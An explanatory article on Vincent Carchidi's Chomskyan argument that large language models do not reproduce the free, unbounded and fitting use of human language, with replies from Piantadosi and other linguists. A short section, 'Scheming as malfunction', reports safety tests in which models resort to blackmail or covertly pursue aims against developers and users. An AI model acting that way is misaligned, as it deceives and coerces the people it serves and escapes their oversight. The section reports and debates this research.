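# Vincent Carchidi's Chomskyan case against large language models as models of human language

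## What ideas from Chomsky does Carchidi's case rest on?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can write fluent prose on almost any subject, but Vincent Carchidi argues that this fluency neither reproduces nor explains the human capacity for language. In his view, what people say is not caused by their surroundings and has no limit in range, yet it fits the situation. Noam Chomsky calls this the "creative aspect of language use", or CALU. Chomsky began generative linguistics, a research programme to find the internal system by which a finite mind generates unlimited sentences. Carchidi argues that anyone who takes the programme's starting point seriously should not mistake an LLM for a speaker.

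Carchidi is an independent researcher in Philadelphia who works on cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, and has also long worked on technology policy. He makes his case in four texts. The fullest is *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024), an article in the journal *Biolinguistics* that criticizes the use of LLMs as models of language by linguists and cognitive scientists. A year later he published a shorter version, *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He also wrote "The creative aspect of human language use", the last chapter of *Artificial Knowledge of Language* (Mendívil-Giró, 2026), a collection of linguists' views on LLMs. A 2026 preprint, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, omits most of his dispute with other linguists and extends the argument to AI agents. Nearly all of his premises come from Chomsky, who took the oldest of them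 from Descartes.

### A test for other minds

René Descartes worked within the "mechanical philosophy", which explained natural events by the parts of things and the contact between them. On this account the human body was an intricate machine, which raised the question of how anyone could tell whether a figure with the skin, veins and gait of a person had a mind. In the *Discourse on Method* of 1637 Descartes offered two tests, the first of which concerned speech. He granted that someone could build a machine to utter words, even particular words in response to particular objects acting on it. But he thought the machine could never arrange words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence, something that "men of the lowest grade of intellect can do".

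Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, spelled this out in 1668. He wrote that he would be unreasonable not to believe other bodies were like him if their signs met certain conditions. The signs would have no fixed connection with the state those bodies were in. They would agree with the signs he used for his own thoughts, and give him new ideas that bore on something already in his mind. Their signs and his would also follow on from one another. Cordemoy's version adds the listener, who comes away from the exchange with a new thought.

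Descartes wrote little about language. Chomsky (2011) acknowledges this in *Creative aspect of language use*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Cartesian Linguistics* that went online in 2011. For Descartes, passing the test showed that a being had an immaterial soul. Chomsky dropped the claim about the soul but kept the description of ordinary speech, as a fact about human freedom that any theory of language has to take into account.

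### Three conditions at once

Take a guest in a friend's living room, looking at a painting of a lake.

Speech is *stimulus-free* when circumstances may prompt it but do not cause it. The guest may say that the picture looks Dutch, that it hangs too low, that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that last summer's camping trip was a disaster, or may say nothing, though the painting is the same in every case. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, notes that a person can talk about elephants with no elephant in sight, or about Lorca's New York poems while surrounded only by elephants and the African landscape.

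This claim has a stronger and a weaker version. Chomsky says outright that ordinary speech is "uncaused". Asoulin makes the more modest claim that causes may well exist but that a scientific theory of language gains nothing by including them. Carchidi mostly uses Chomsky's wording. The modest version is much easier to defend, but it does less to distinguish a person from a machine.

Speech is *unbounded* when there is no limit on what it can express. The guest can always make another remark about the painting, about the boat on the lake, or the boat on the lake below the hill, or the boat on the lake below the hill behind the church. Linguists call this nesting of phrases inside phrases recursion. Carchidi admits that people rely heavily on stock phrases, but their capacity to form new sentences has no limit. He also requires the new sentences to express thoughts, not just to be new strings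 of words.

Speech is *appropriate* when it fits the situation and makes sense to others. If the guest brings up the camping trip and the friend remembers the same grey water, the remark makes sense. If the friend was never on the trip, it may only puzzle. "Fits" cannot mean "was caused by", because that would contradict the first condition. Carchidi, following the philosopher James McGilvray, also denies that it means "serves a purpose", since the camping remark need not serve any. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, offers a description rather than a definition, writing that creative speech can produce thoughts in others that they recognise they could have expressed themselves. Carchidi concedes that the exact content of the condition is elusive. Asoulin adds that when a remark does not fit, listeners impose a reading on which it does. Some of the appropriateness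 therefore comes from the listener, which makes it harder to use as a test for telling a mind from a machine.

Carchidi insists on all three properties together because he claims that any being with only one or two of them can be explained in mechanical terms. A program that strings random words together produces endless output that doesn't depend on the painting, but the output doesn't fit any situation. A museum audio guide that starts when a visitor walks up plays fitting commentary, but the visitor's approach triggers every word. Speech with all three properties is neither determined nor random.

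If the guest could choose freely, but only from ten polite remarks on a card, the guest's speech would be bounded. Yet a choice that is both free and fitting seems just as hard to explain with ten remarks as with ten million. So the difficulty lies in the combination of freedom and fit, and unboundedness is the part science has been able to explain.

### Chomsky against Skinner

The remarks about the wallpaper and the camping trip come from Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Skinner, a behaviourist psychologist, had studied how rats learn to press a bar for food. If pressing the bar releases a pellet only when a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then. "Stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in this experiment, because anyone can point to the light before the rat moves. Skinner's 1957 book applied the same terms to speech.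 On his account, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" does so under the control of "extremely subtle properties" of the picture.

Chomsky replied by listing other things the person might have said. For each one, Skinner could only name another property of the painting. On Skinner's account, someone who says "red" in front of a red chair is under the control of redness, and someone who says "chair" is under the control of chairness. Because a thing has as many properties as a language has ways to describe it, the account fits any response and so predicts nothing. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. He raised a similar problem with proper names, since he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever being stimulated by the man or the city.

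This is decisive against Skinner, but it does not show that speech has no causes. Chomsky took that stronger view only later. In 1959 he expected that predicting what a complex organism does would require knowing its internal structure, and he called the factors Skinner had left out "no doubt, amenable to scientific study".

Carchidi needs the stronger view, but an obvious objection to Chomsky is that the causes of speech lie in the brain and its surroundings and are too many and too tangled to list, like the forces on a leaf in the wind. The preprint *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* replies that this assumes what is in dispute, and that even a complete map of the physiology would not explain why the words suited the occasion. The first reply only shifts the burden of proof. The second is stronger, but it depends on a notion of appropriateness that nobody has managed to define.

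### Splitting Descartes' problem

Descartes treated two questions as one: how a finite body produces an unlimited variety of sentences, and why a person produces a particular sentence at a particular moment. Neither seemed to have a mechanical answer, so he explained both by appealing to the soul.

The first puzzle gave way in the twentieth century, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Emil Post worked out the general theory of computability. It shows how a fixed, finite set of instructions can yield endless output. Two rules are enough for a toy case:

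1. "It rained" is a sentence.
2. Put "Ann says that" in front of any sentence, and the result is a sentence.

These few rules generate "Ann says that it rained", "Ann says that Ann says that it rained", and so on without end. In his 2017 essay *The Galilean Challenge*, Chomsky says the theory made it possible to study part of the old problem directly. Linguists could now ask what finite system in the brain generates the sentences of a language.

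The two rules don't determine when anyone should bring up Ann. Computability theory explains that half of the problem no better than Descartes did, and Chomsky thinks it may remain unexplained. He distinguishes "problems", on which human minds can make progress, from "mysteries", which may exceed their grasp, and he counts the free use of language as a mystery. In *The Galilean Challenge* he quotes two neuroscientists, Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who say that even for something as simple as raising an arm, researchers have some idea of the puppet and its strings but no insight into the mind of the puppeteer.

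Carchidi's reason for the pessimism is that scientific reasoning deals with what is determined or random, and CALU is neither. He notes, however, that Chomsky never calls the mystery permanent, and according to the 2026 preprint an explanation could still be found, perhaps one that does not match current ideas of causation. History also gives some reason to be cautious about the pessimism. In 1637, endless novelty from a finite body seemed as far beyond mechanism as the free choice of words does now, and it took three centuries and some new mathematics to show that a mechanism could produce it.

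Carchidi traces several of Chomsky's best-known commitments to the decision to study one half of the problem and leave the other. Linguists separate *competence*, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in speaking and understanding. Chomsky compares this to arithmetic, where someone who gets a long multiplication wrong in their head because they run out of memory still knows how to multiply. Carchidi adds a more drastic reason for the distinction. Performance includes the free choice of what to say, and if no science can explain that choice, a science of language has to study competence. Asoulin had drawn the same conclusion a decade earlier.

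Generative linguists attribute competence to a *language faculty*, an innate mental system that generates structured sentences and pairs them with meanings. They call the theory of its initial, genetically based state *Universal Grammar*. Carchidi agrees with McGilvray that if people can speak independently of their surroundings, the faculty must also run on its own resources and on internal prompts, while passing its products to the rest of the mind. He also borrows the linguist Mark Baker's argument that if general-purpose intelligence were enough for CALU, purposeful animals should show it, and none does. This argument is hasty, because animals might just have too little general-purpose intelligence. Carchidi thinks the faculty makes the free use of language possible but does not explain it.

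Studying competence on its own means setting aside much of what people actually say. Chomsky defends this by pointing to physics, and he often claims a "Galilean style" for his field, as Collins (2023) observes in *Generative linguistics*. Galileo found the laws of falling bodies by ignoring the air and friction that affect every real fall. Generative linguists using the *Galilean method* likewise ignore slips, interruptions and limits of memory, in the hope of finding simple principles underneath. Carchidi links the method to a lowering of expectations. Physics made progress once it stopped trying to satisfy common sense, and he thinks linguistics makes progress by not trying to explain why people say what they say. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi thinks the success of LLMs refutes the method.

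Chomsky makes a separate argument about where competence comes from, based on the *poverty of the stimulus*. He argues that what children hear underdetermines the grammar they end up with, so something innate must guide them. His example is "Birds that fly instinctively swim", in which either the flying or the swimming may be instinctive. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", only the swimming can be instinctive, even though "fly" is fewer words away from the adverb and flying by instinct makes more sense for birds. Speakers link the adverb to "swim" because "that fly" sits inside the subject, which makes "swim" the closer verb in the structure of the sentence. Chomsky holds that people know this without relevant evidence, and that children grasp the dependence of grammar on structure by about the age of three, without instruction. He concludes that this knowledge is innate. His notes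 refer readers to Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine, who take a different view based on how children form complex questions.

The poverty of the stimulus concerns how children acquire a grammar, while CALU concerns how speakers then use it. A machine that learned grammar from as much speech as a child hears would weaken the first argument but not the second. Baker has tried to connect the two by arguing that CALU must itself be innate, because nobody can even specify what a child would have to learn in order not to be an automaton. Our inability to specify it is weak evidence that children don't learn it, and Carchidi only calls Baker's conclusion plausible.

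### How developers make an LLM and a chatbot

An LLM starts as a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a body of text that software has cut into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Mendívil-Giró estimates that a hundred tokens of English make about seventy-five words. During *pretraining*, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, and backpropagation adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely next time. The network has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has ever written, so counting which words follow which would not be enough. There are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe. After pretraining, the network can continue text but does not yet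 hold a conversation. To make a chatbot, developers embed the LLM in software that manages the turns of a dialogue and train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To make an agent, they connect the model to tools and run it in a loop in which it gathers context, acts and checks the result. Carchidi distinguishes "LLM" from "LLM-powered chatbot" because developers have deliberately shaped the chatbot's answers to suit its users.

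## Why does Carchidi say that language models do not use language as people do?

In his 2024 article, Carchidi assesses LLMs against each condition of CALU, starting from the fact that a chatbot writes because someone has typed something. He argues that LLMs are therefore stimulus-controlled, whereas people are stimulus-free. He also argues that LLMs are unbounded only in a weak sense, and that their output is appropriate only insofar as it serves a purpose that people have set.

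### Three verdicts

When a user types "The painting of the lake looks", the LLM continues the text one token at a time. Carchidi thinks that any such system, however large, will produce an output, and that the output will be a likely continuation of the input. He also thinks that, unless someone has instructed it otherwise, the system will not decide to stay silent, change the way it generates tokens or open a conversation of its own, whereas the guest in the living room could stay silent or change the subject.

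The software often picks the next token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Carchidi grants this but thinks it changes nothing, because the model still processes its input by a procedure that people set. He thinks a chatbot that refuses a request is no freer, because the refusal is also a reply to the prompt, and developers trained the model to give it.

He concedes more on unboundedness. He accepts that LLMs can combine words in endless new ways, and cites work by McCoy and colleagues that found new syntactic structures in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. But he doubts that new strings amount to new thoughts. His evidence is mostly indirect. He points to poor results on tests of grammatical knowledge and to "hallucinations", the fluent falsehoods that chatbots sometimes produce, which he links to a failure to pair form with meaning. The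 point about hallucinations is weak, because a sentence has to mean something to be false. In his 2025 essay, Carchidi also says that LLMs are confined to a "pre-sorted list of words, phrases, or sentences", which contradicts his concession about unboundedness. An LLM has a fixed list of tokens, much as English has a fixed alphabet, but it can combine those tokens into new sentences.

Chatbots seem to do best on appropriateness, since their replies usually suit the question. Carchidi responds that developers bring this about by training them on human feedback. Unlike the guest's remark about the camping trip, the replies then serve a definite goal: to be useful, ethical and legal on other people's terms. He also rejects base LLMs, which have not had this training, on the grounds that developers would not need to train them further if their output were already appropriate.

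Together, these two points mean that an LLM cannot meet the condition. If its answers don't fit, it fails, and if training makes them fit, the fit is merely functional. Carchidi's conclusion therefore depends on whether the fit of human speech really is different in kind.

### Passing Turing's test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. Jones and Bergen reported in 2024 that people could not tell GPT-4 from a human in such a test, and Carchidi is willing to grant that LLMs pass. Lupyan (2025) goes further in *Large language models have learned to use language* and urges researchers to accept that they have entered a "post-Turing test era". Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, likewise think the mastery that large models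 show in normal usage is self-evident.

Carchidi replies that Turing and Descartes were testing for different things. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and proposed his game to replace it. Descartes wanted to detect a real property, having a mind, and Chomsky compares Descartes's test to a litmus test for acidity. A machine that passes Turing's test gives people a reason to start talking about "thinking machines", as McGilvray puts it, but does not settle any scientific question about minds. Carchidi adds that the machine in Turing's game has no choice but to take part.

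That last point is true, but a judge could never learn it from the conversation. The human contestant also answers when asked, and nothing on the screen shows that she could have walked out. Descartes' own wording is also a problem for Carchidi, because Descartes asked for fitting replies to whatever anyone said in the machine's presence, and chatbots now give them. Carchidi relies on Descartes' exclusion of machines that utter words because some object has acted on them. But Descartes expected an observer to notice the difference in the speech itself, whereas an observer has to know how an LLM works to exclude it.

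Carchidi partly admits the difficulty. To look for free speech in an invention that people must prompt and direct is, he writes, "nearly self-defeating".

### Productive but unfree

*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* carries no author's name because the manuscript is under peer review. It is attributed to Carchidi because it reaches the same verdicts as his signed work, uses the same notion of functional appropriateness and cites many of the same sources. The manuscript's central distinction, between productivity and creativity, comes partly from the philosopher Richard McDonough. *Productivity* is the power to combine given elements, according to given rules, into new structures. *Creativity* is the use of that power in ways that fit the situation without depending on any identifiable stimulus. Carchidi complains that people see LLMs become more productive and conclude that they are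 becoming more creative.

He tests the distinction on a hard case, an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Most people would call a mathematician who disproved this creative. Carchidi accepts the disproof but calls the model "productive, but unfree". He says the model probably took several runs, and that the successful run was related to its input in the same way as the failed ones. People judged which output served their ends. He thinks this would hold even if the model "knew" that its disproof was correct.

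*On the Creativity of AI Agents* similarly distinguishes creative outputs from the processes and the personal and social dimensions behind them. It concludes that LLM agents can produce creative outputs, though not at the most sophisticated levels, but lack key aspects of those processes and dimensions. By that distinction, the disproof could be creative in one sense. Carchidi reserves the word "creative" for free use, so part of his disagreement with people who call LLMs creative is about the meaning of the word. The substantive part is his claim that people's use of their productive powers has no cause of the kind a prompt provides.

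The preprint also changes what counts as evidence. In 2025 Carchidi had supported his verdict on unboundedness with models' distorted outputs, their lapses in following instructions and a study by Murphy and colleagues of OpenAI's o3 model. Such evidence quickly goes out of date, so a case against LLMs that depends on their mistakes has to be revised as new models are released. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one prompt from Murphy and colleagues, which asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can refer both to a group of aliens and to the action of pleasing. Both are professional linguists, but they were unsure how to answer it. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about the verb. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that they cherry-picked the prompt and that one prompt proves little.

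Carchidi's 2026 argument does not depend on agents making mistakes, and he says outright that their comprehension, consistency and reliability are not at stake. On his account, even an ideal agent that did exactly what its user specified would still be acting as a function of its input. He also treats the models' progress as support for his argument. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 as far from usable in practice, and in 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Carchidi takes this improvement to show that developers are fitting the output ever more closely to human purposes.

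This makes the argument more robust but also much harder to test. No benchmark result or piece of writing, however good, could count against it. Only behaviour without an identifiable stimulus could, and agents come closest to showing such behaviour.

### Agents and Moltbook

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands in a loop until the task is done. Carchidi classes it with chatbots because a user's request starts the loop. He reviews a published catalogue of eighteen agent designs, including some that criticise their own plans, vote with other agents or anticipate a user's goals from data around them. In every case he finds that human goals lie behind the agent's actions and that inputs trigger those actions, even if after a delay.

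Saying that a stimulus controls an agent's actions explains less the longer the agent works. After several hours, its inputs include the original request, hundreds of files, error messages, search results and its own earlier notes. Someone can always pick one of these as the stimulus for the latest action, but often only after seeing the action. Chomsky criticized Skinner for identifying stimuli in this way. Carchidi's claim that for an LLM "there is no difficulty identifying a controlling stimulus" is plausible when a model answers a single question, but much less plausible when an agent works for a day.

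Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looks like a better candidate for free behaviour. Within days the agents had generated over 120,000 posts, including some about forming unions and some about a new religion called "Crustafarianism". Carchidi points out that people register the agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and that a "heartbeat" function prompts them to take part at intervals. He concludes that the posts still depend on identifiable inputs and are appropriate only as an imitation of human social media. The fact that people direct the agents does undercut the more excited readings of Moltbook. The heartbeat is weaker evidence, since it explains when an agent posts but not why it came up with Crustafarianism.

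The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has tentatively suggested, roughly, that developers could free an agent by adding randomness. In 2025 Carchidi doubted that this would work, because human speech is neither determined nor random, yet it suits the occasion. Earlier in the same essay, replying to the writer Philip Ball's account of agency in simple creatures, he notes that a fruit fly that varies its turns at random does not show free will, and that a cockroach that flees moving air along a random path is not free of the stimulus that set it running. He is right about randomness, because noise can loosen the tie between stimulus and response but cannot make the response suit the occasion.

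Carchidi sets more demanding conditions for agents set loose in an open-ended environment. An agent would have to act independently of identifiable stimuli and in ways that others judge appropriate, and those others must not be judging it as "an extension of themselves". This last condition depends on the judges' attitude, so two people could watch the same agent do the same thing and disagree about whether it had met the condition, and nothing in its behaviour would settle their disagreement.

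### Scheming as malfunction

Some safety researchers test whether LLMs will resort to blackmail or "scheme", meaning covertly pursue an aim against the wishes of their developers or users. Carchidi thinks the results show a machine malfunctioning rather than a model with inclinations of its own. He argues that the model's output depends on the test environment and that the researchers label it by its content, so they call a text containing a threat "blackmail". He also objects that the word "misaligned" implies intentions that nobody has established.

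Carchidi's objection to loaded words is fair, but he goes too far when he says that such research is possible only because the model cannot choose otherwise. Psychologists run experiments that find regularities in how people behave under pressure, and few conclude that their subjects had no choice. Calling the behaviour a "malfunction" also doesn't make it less dangerous, because an agent can send a threatening email whether or not it is inclined to.

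### Does the prompt explain the answer?

If you ask a friend what she thought of a film, she may give you a ten-minute theory about the soundtrack. Your question explains why she spoke but does little to explain the theory. Likewise, a prompt does little to explain what an LLM writes in response. If you gave the same prompt to GPT-2 and to the model that disproved an Erdős conjecture, only the second could plausibly produce a disproof, so the difference must lie inside the models.

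Carchidi can accept this, since in 2024 he wrote of internal as well as external control. Engineers can in principle record a model's parameters, its prompt and the random numbers used to choose its words, then run the computation again and get the same text. Nobody can do this with a person. This difference is the best evidence for his contrast, but it may only reflect what we know, since we built the model and can inspect it but can't see what, if anything, causes a person to say something.

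Carchidi has already said that anyone who assumes such hidden causes assumes what is in dispute, and that even a full map of the body would not explain why a speaker's words suited the occasion. The second reply is a problem for his account of machines. Engineers already have the full map of an LLM, a vast list of numbers that does not explain, in any way a person could follow, why a reply was tactful or a proof valid. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject this sort of pessimism, quote Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark that explaining a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp "may be intractable". If a complete map does not explain why human speech suits the occasion, it does not seem to explain why a chatbot's reply does either.

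Carchidi responds that a chatbot's replies suit the situation because of the people who trained it. But people also learn from others what to say. Children learn what suits a funeral or a birthday party from relatives who correct them, laugh or go quiet. Carchidi does not address this parallel directly. He comes closest with Baker's argument that no child could learn how not to be an automaton, and with his own remark in 2024 that no theory lists every circumstance and the utterances that would suit it. LLMs do not work from such a list either, and they often give suitable replies to questions that nobody asked them in training.

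Carchidi could better reply that training gives a person standards without dictating how she uses them. Someone who has learned what people expect at a funeral can still decide to break the rule, and the other mourners may understand why. But to show that LLMs lack this ability, he would need evidence of what they do when standards conflict or don't cover a situation, beyond the fact that they need a prompt.

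### LLMs as models of CALU

*Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect*, a commentary published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in July 2026, uses Chomsky's term "creative aspect of language use" (CALU) to support a conclusion contrary to Carchidi's. It calls LLMs "the first viable scientific models of CALU" because, according to its abstract, they produce fluent language that suits the situation and offer concrete hypotheses about the mechanism. The commentary endorses Futrell and Mahowald's call to bring LLMs into linguistics and proposes the bolder aim of finding the mechanisms behind linguistic creativity.

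Neither reason answers Carchidi's charge of stimulus control, and he would class the fitting replies as functional. But those replies do more to weaken his view of people than his view of LLMs. He finds appropriateness "difficult to square with causality", and in 2024 he drew on Baker's argument that judging what fits takes *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, which seemed beyond the reach of computation. LLMs weaken this argument even if they are not free, because they are mechanisms that now routinely reply fittingly across an open-ended range of situations. Carchidi can still insist that human appropriateness is something more than this, but he would then have to explain what more it involves, and he has said that the condition is elusive.

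### What Carchidi does not claim

In 2024 Carchidi wrote that nothing in principle prevents silicon from supporting the free use of language, and he imagined a machine that acts on its own without prompts or constant repair. He thought that the mechanisms behind stimulus-freedom and unboundedness were computable. Developers might reproduce them, he thought, probably by building in separate modules, but not with the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. He thought appropriateness would be harder to reproduce, and he doubted that all three mechanisms together would be enough. A year later he wrote that whether future AI could replicate the ability was an open question, with reasons for doubt.

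In the preprint, Carchidi expects LLMs to keep helping with mathematics and sees no barrier to their having large effects on the economy and culture. He writes that a productive machine under human control can be so useful "precisely because it behaves mechanically".

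## Can a language model be a theory of human language?

An LLM might fail to be a speaker and still be a good theory of what speakers know, just as a computer simulation of a hurricane can help meteorologists understand storms without being one. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that LLMs are real theories of language, and better ones than anything generative linguists have produced. This claim could be true even if Carchidi is right that chatbots do not speak freely, so he needs a separate reply to it.

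### Fitting a model as choosing a theory

People usually state a theory in words or equations, whereas an LLM is a huge file of numbers. Piantadosi, who takes the idea that such a network can be a theory from the linguist Marco Baroni, defends it with an imaginary physicist. She does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, so she writes one equation that covers both options:

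F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

Here F is the force, r is the distance, and α is a number she estimates from measurements. The first theory is right if the best value of α is close to 1, and the second is right if it is close to 0. She has therefore chosen between the theories by fitting a parameter. Piantadosi thinks that training an LLM does the same with billions of parameters, which together cover an enormous range of theories. Training searches for the theory that makes the training text most probable.

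He then rewrites the physicist's equation in a needlessly obscure form, so that nobody could see at a glance what α means. The equation still contains the theory, and he thinks the same holds for an LLM. He admits that researchers understand little of what the parameters represent, and compares the field to medicine at a time when people knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why.

The comparison is too favorable to LLMs. The physicist knew what each value of α would mean before she measured anything, so she had her answer once she fitted α to the data. Researchers who train an LLM get a model that predicts well, but they still have to find out which theory they have chosen. Piantadosi replies that a scientific theory need not be easy to understand, and that language, like the stock market, may be too complicated for a simple theory.

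His better evidence is that researchers can use LLMs to test claims about language. An LLM is precise enough to run as a program, so its predictions can be shown to be wrong. On SyntaxGym, a standard set of tests covering many grammatical constructions, a variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%, while supporters of minimalism, Chomsky's later theory of syntax, do not seem to have entered a grammar. Researchers can also compare networks. Some that could in principle compute any function are bad at predicting text, which counts against Chomsky's dismissal of LLMs as an "Anything goes" theory. Transformers do better partly because they can draw on words from much earlier in a passage, which suggests that this ability matters for language.

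LLMs also handle syntax and meaning together. They represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects both aspects of its meaning and the positions it can occupy, and a single mechanism uses these numbers to predict what follows. Generative linguists usually treat syntax as a separate system, and Chomsky's example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like it. All ten had the same structure, and the first was "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly". Critics objected that some of the others made sense, such as one about black, shiny kangaroos. Piantadosi wondered whether people would do any better. One prompt proves little, but it shows that a system can copy a sentence's structure without a separate component for syntax.

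### Simulation against simple principles

Engineers trained LLMs on text as people had written it, without separating competence from performance, and the models still learned to write grammatically. Piantadosi concludes that linguists never needed Chomsky's rules of method, and that the rules did harm by keeping linguists from considering neural networks.

Chomsky had defended those rules in a 2012 interview. He imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that processes endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He said the computer would predict the next scene better than any physicist, but nobody would gain the kind of understanding that science aims at.

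Piantadosi answers that in a complex system people often cannot work out what a set of principles implies. Traders may each follow a simple rule, such as maximising profit, and still produce booms and crashes that nobody could have deduced from the rule. So researchers simulate the traders, and if the simulated market does not behave like a real one, they know they have missed a principle. LLMs reproduce the large-scale patterns of language, he says, and generative theories have never passed a comparable test. He thinks the fact that a new approach could overtake half a century of grammatical theory itself refutes the Galilean method.

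That goes too far. In a market simulation the modeller chooses the traders' rules, so the result tests those rules. The builders of an LLM choose its architecture and training task, but not a grammar. Its success is good evidence about what kinds of system can learn language, but much weaker evidence about which grammar it has learned. Rawski and Baumont, two of Piantadosi's critics, also point out that a Sun-centred model of the planets once predicted their motions less accurately than an Earth-centred one. Piantadosi replies that physicists constantly test their theories against rivals, spending billions of dollars to do so. He is right, but the example still shows that a theory can be worth keeping even when a rival predicts better.

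### What Carchidi says linguists gave up

Carchidi favours studying an idealised competence and leaving performance aside because he thinks no science can directly explain the free use of language. He cites Asoulin's view that anyone who tried to build a theory of it would find "no scientifically interesting regularities". Carchidi argues that LLMs don't help identify or clarify the problem of free use, so their success gives linguists no reason to drop the idealisation.

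Carchidi thinks Piantadosi mistakes the Galilean method for ignoring data. Chomsky first discussed the "Galilean style" at length in his 1980 book *Rules and Representations*, right after distinguishing problems from mysteries and calling the freedom to choose inexplicable. He described the style as a "narrower version" of Descartes' view that people can study what influences human action but not the free action itself. Carchidi reads this as an analogy between Descartes, who thought science could understand the body but not the soul, and the physicists who lowered their expectations. Chomsky suggested that physics may owe its success to a lucky match between the human mind and some part of the world. Linguists have had no such luck with the free use of language, so, on Carchidi's reading, they lower their expectations first, and this guides which data they collect.

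This explains well why Chomsky idealises, but it answers only part of the complaint. Piantadosi also objects that generative linguists seldom compare their principles with very different ones on the same data. A grammar with modest aims need not predict what a guest will say about a painting, but it still has to predict which sentences the guest would accept as English.

### Why count this only against LLMs?

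Carchidi admits that generative linguistics does not explain creative use either, but he argues that generative linguists have at least recognised the problem, divided it and proposed a mechanism for the part they can study. He also borrows a standard from the philosopher Dupre, who thinks a new theory should do what older ones could not "without discarding the reasons we found the prior approach plausible". Carchidi thinks people who offer LLMs as theories discard the main reason, the creative aspect of language use.

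Carchidi compares an LLM alone with a grammar plus linguists' explanation of what the grammar is for, which makes the comparison uneven. A minimalist grammar alone is a set of operations for building sentences, and none of them involves freedom. Linguists add that the grammar describes competence rather than use, and a researcher could say the same about an LLM.

Chomsky's own standards for grammars also make it hard to count silence about use as a failure. Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, explain the three levels he set out in the 1960s:

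- *Observational adequacy*: the grammar generates all the sentences of the language and nothing else.
- *Descriptive adequacy*: it also gives each sentence the right structure. "Pancakes or bacon and eggs" needs two structures, because the eggs may come only with the bacon or with whichever of the two the diner picks.
- *Explanatory adequacy*: it also explains why a child with the available data would arrive at this grammar and not another.

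An LLM can fail at any of these levels, and Portelance and Jasbi think they fall especially short at the third. But none of the levels requires a grammar to explain why the diner mentioned pancakes. Carchidi can point out that Chomsky called creative use "the central fact" that a significant linguistic theory must address. But generative linguists address it by deliberately setting it aside, and anyone who works with LLMs can do the same.

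Carchidi's argument shows that LLMs, like grammars, do not explain the free use of language. It does not show that they fail as theories of competence. To support that claim, he relies on other linguists' evidence about how LLMs learn and how they judge sentences. His reply does succeed against Piantadosi's more ambitious claim that the distinction between competence and performance is unnecessary.

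### The distinction comes back

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, show with an example why researchers need something like it. GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" and about 1 in 2⁵⁵ to the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

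To find out what GPT-2 has learned about grammar, researchers must therefore separate grammar from word frequency, length and plausibility. They do this with pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, checking, for example, whether the model gives "are" or "is" the higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet". Psycholinguists test people in much the same way, and in both cases researchers infer competence from performance. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, the philosopher Raphaël Millière expects that identifying the algorithms inside LLMs will let researchers separate competence from performance in machines as well as in people.

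Engineers could build LLMs without this distinction, but researchers would struggle to study them without it. This supports Carchidi's conclusion but undermines his reason for it. The distinction is just as useful for GPT-2 as for people, even though nobody supposes that GPT-2 chooses its words freely. It is useful because many factors affect any piece of language at once, which would be true even if human speech were entirely determined.

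### Formal and functional competence

In a 2024 paper that Carchidi criticises, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues make a different distinction. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use the language in real situations, which also draws on non-linguistic abilities. Someone who answers a logic puzzle incorrectly but in flawless English has shown only formal competence.

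The distinction between formal and functional competence rests on evidence that the brain handles language separately from other high-level thought. Piantadosi uses the same evidence, noting that people with aphasia, a language disorder, can often still reason and do mathematics. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that LLMs had acquired much of formal competence but not functional competence. To close the gap, they proposed systems with separate modules, which engineers could build in or which might form during training. Their conclusion about functional competence is much less plausible now that a model has disproved an Erdős conjecture.

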